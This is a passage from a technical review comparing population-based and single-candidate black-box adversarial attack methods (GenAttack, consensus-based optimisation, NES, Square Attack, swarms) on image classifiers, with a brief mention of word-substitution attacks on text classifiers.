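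This attack has no original image and no L∞ limit, so it depends on the generator to draw the requested class recognisably. If an evolved 3 looks like a 9, a classifier that labels it a 9 is correct. Nesmachnow and Toutouh report that people could classify all the images correctly, but they don't describe a test with human judges.

### Word substitutions

Alzantot and colleagues applied a similar genetic algorithm to text in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each candidate is a version of the original text. Mutation replaces a word with one of similar meaning that a language model rates as likely in context, and crossover takes each word from one of two parents. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against a sentiment classifier and 70% against a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

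### Local optima

Neither version of the GenAttack paper removes crossover or runs a single mutating candidate to test the claim that a population helps the search avoid poor local optima. A single child per generation needed the fewest queries in the linear model, but that model has no local optima. The case for a larger population therefore depends largely on whether real networks have local optima that would trap a simpler search.

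In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran a local search many times on each image with different random seeds. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values, keeping changes that don't reduce the objective, until the label changes. It then reduces each change as far as it can without restoring the original label. The runs ended with different perturbations and different objective values, which Zarzecki and Arabas take as evidence that the objective has many local optima.

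But this search would also give different results from run to run on a classifier without local optima, because each run stops when it reaches the border between two classes, and runs can reach that border at different points. Suppose the label changes as soon as the increases to two pixel values add up to 0.1. One run might add the whole 0.1 to the first pixel, and another might add 0.05 to each. Their objective values would differ too, because the objective penalises large perturbations.

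Zarzecki and Arabas then compared seven population methods in untargeted attacks, all with 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds. The genetic algorithm was among the best. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.2 and a small penalty on perturbation size, it succeeded on 97.4% of images, while the other methods ranged from 53.3% to 89.6%. Without the penalty, it succeeded on 57.1%, and every success came in the first round, when the candidates are still random noise. They didn't test a single-candidate attack, so the results don't establish whether using a population is worthwhile.

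### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, studied a population method without parents or crossover. All candidates move toward a weighted average of the population, called the consensus point, and add random noise. Candidates far from the consensus point get more noise. If fitness is F and the temperature is τ, the consensus point is

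c = Σᵢ xᵢ exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ).

GenAttack uses the same softmax weights to select parents. If it drew two parents with these weights and took each value from either one with equal chance, the average child before mutation would equal c. Crossover in the published code favours the fitter parent, so the average child is closer to the best candidates than c is.

Roith and colleagues also studied a variant called consensus hopping, in which all the candidates jump to the consensus point and spread out again with a fixed amount of noise. They proved that for a smooth fitness function and infinitely many candidates, consensus hopping and NES both approximate gradient ascent on the fitness. For a step of size s, both errors are proportional to s^(3/2), so they shrink faster than the step does. A method that only weights candidates by fitness can therefore behave like a gradient estimator. The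 proof doesn't cover GenAttack, which has only a few candidates and combines them differently.

In experiments, consensus hopping and NES performed almost identically. The ordinary consensus method did better on some tasks. The table shows success rates and median query counts for targeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The ImageNet attacks searched a coarser perturbation:

| Images and network | NES | Consensus hopping | Consensus-based optimisation |
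|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 100%, 1,786 | 100%, 1,837 | 100%, 310 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.3%, 7,651 | 97.9%, 7,651 | 96.5%, 7,800 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.2%, 5,305 | 98.6%, 5,356 | 99.1%, 3,730 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.9%, 4,234 | 99.9%, 4,234 | 99.8%, 2,239 |

Roith and colleagues conclude that the consensus method loses its advantage on hard tasks such as targeted ImageNet attacks. This holds for Inception-v3, where it averaged 14,478 queries and NES averaged 10,164, but its median was clearly lower than NES's on the other two networks. The consensus method used 50 candidates and rescored ten in each round. GenAttack used six candidates and had a median of 11,081 queries on Inception-v3, so a larger population doesn't necessarily mean more queries. However, the two tests used different images and search grids.

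### Populations against single candidates

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the same experiments. Roith and colleagues gave the consensus method the random squares of the Square Attack, with a population of ten. They compared its untargeted ImageNet results with the Square Attack's published ones, which come from improving a single image:

| Network | Population of ten: failures, mean queries | Square Attack: failures, mean queries |
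|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.2%, 227 | 0.3%, 197 |
| ResNet-50 | 0%, 96 | 0%, 73 |
| VGG-16 | 0%, 40 | 0%, 31 |

The single-candidate method needed 13% to 24% fewer queries than the consensus method, with similar changes to the image. These results show no sign that a population helps, although the consensus method also differs by pulling its candidates together.

The result was the opposite when the attack could change only one pixel. A single-candidate search fooled Inception-v3 on 4.3% of images, VGG-16 on 4.8% and AlexNet on 5.9%. The consensus method fooled them on 7.5%, 11.0% and 15.0%, and differential evolution, another population method, did about as well. When the single-candidate search succeeded, it took a median of 18 to 28 queries, although it had at least 10,000 available, which suggests that it otherwise got stuck. But moving one pixel around an image gives a search little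 feedback to guide it, whereas GenAttack can make small changes to every value.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh also found an advantage in using a population. They compared their evolutionary algorithm with a mutation-only local search that restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary algorithm produced 28% more adversarial images for digits and 36% more for CIFAR-10. The local search lacked both a population and crossover, so the test can't separate their effects. The comparison also counted every adversarial image, so a search could score higher by producing many similar ones, while GenAttack needs only one.

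Mosli and colleagues varied the size of the swarm on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a fixed limit of 0.15:

| Particles | Success | Mean queries | Approximate rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 215 | 22 |
| 50 | 90% | 912 | 18 |
| 100 | 96% | 1,618 | 16 |

Larger swarms succeeded more often, but using ten times as many particles reduced the number of rounds by only about a quarter. The larger swarms also used many more queries, and Mosli and colleagues didn't try using those queries to restart the small swarm instead. If each restart had the same 63% chance of success as the first run, at least one of three runs would succeed about 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a run is more likely to fail on an image where an earlier run failed.

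### Crossover

No one seems to have published a test of GenAttack without crossover. The nearest experiment is in *POBA-GA*, where Chen, Su and colleagues varied the probability of crossover and found that fitness improved fastest when every pair of parents was crossed. They attribute this to POBA-GA's low mutation rate (one child in a thousand on ImageNet), because without crossover most children would be exact copies of a parent and waste a query.

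Even when mutation occurs in POBA-GA, it only multiplies some changes by a number between 0 and 2, so it can't reverse a change or alter a pixel value that the perturbation leaves untouched. The search therefore relies on crossover for nearly all its new candidates and would almost stop without it. In GenAttack, every child mutates and mutation can move a value in either direction, so the result is weak evidence about whether GenAttack needs crossover.

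Other studies kept crossover but changed its type. Lapid and colleagues found that swapping the segment between two points worked better than swapping everything after one point. *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a genetic algorithm with modified crossover and mutation that beat three swarm methods on 13 of 15 standard test functions. Those functions aren't image classifiers, and crossover's contribution is unknown because both operators changed at once.
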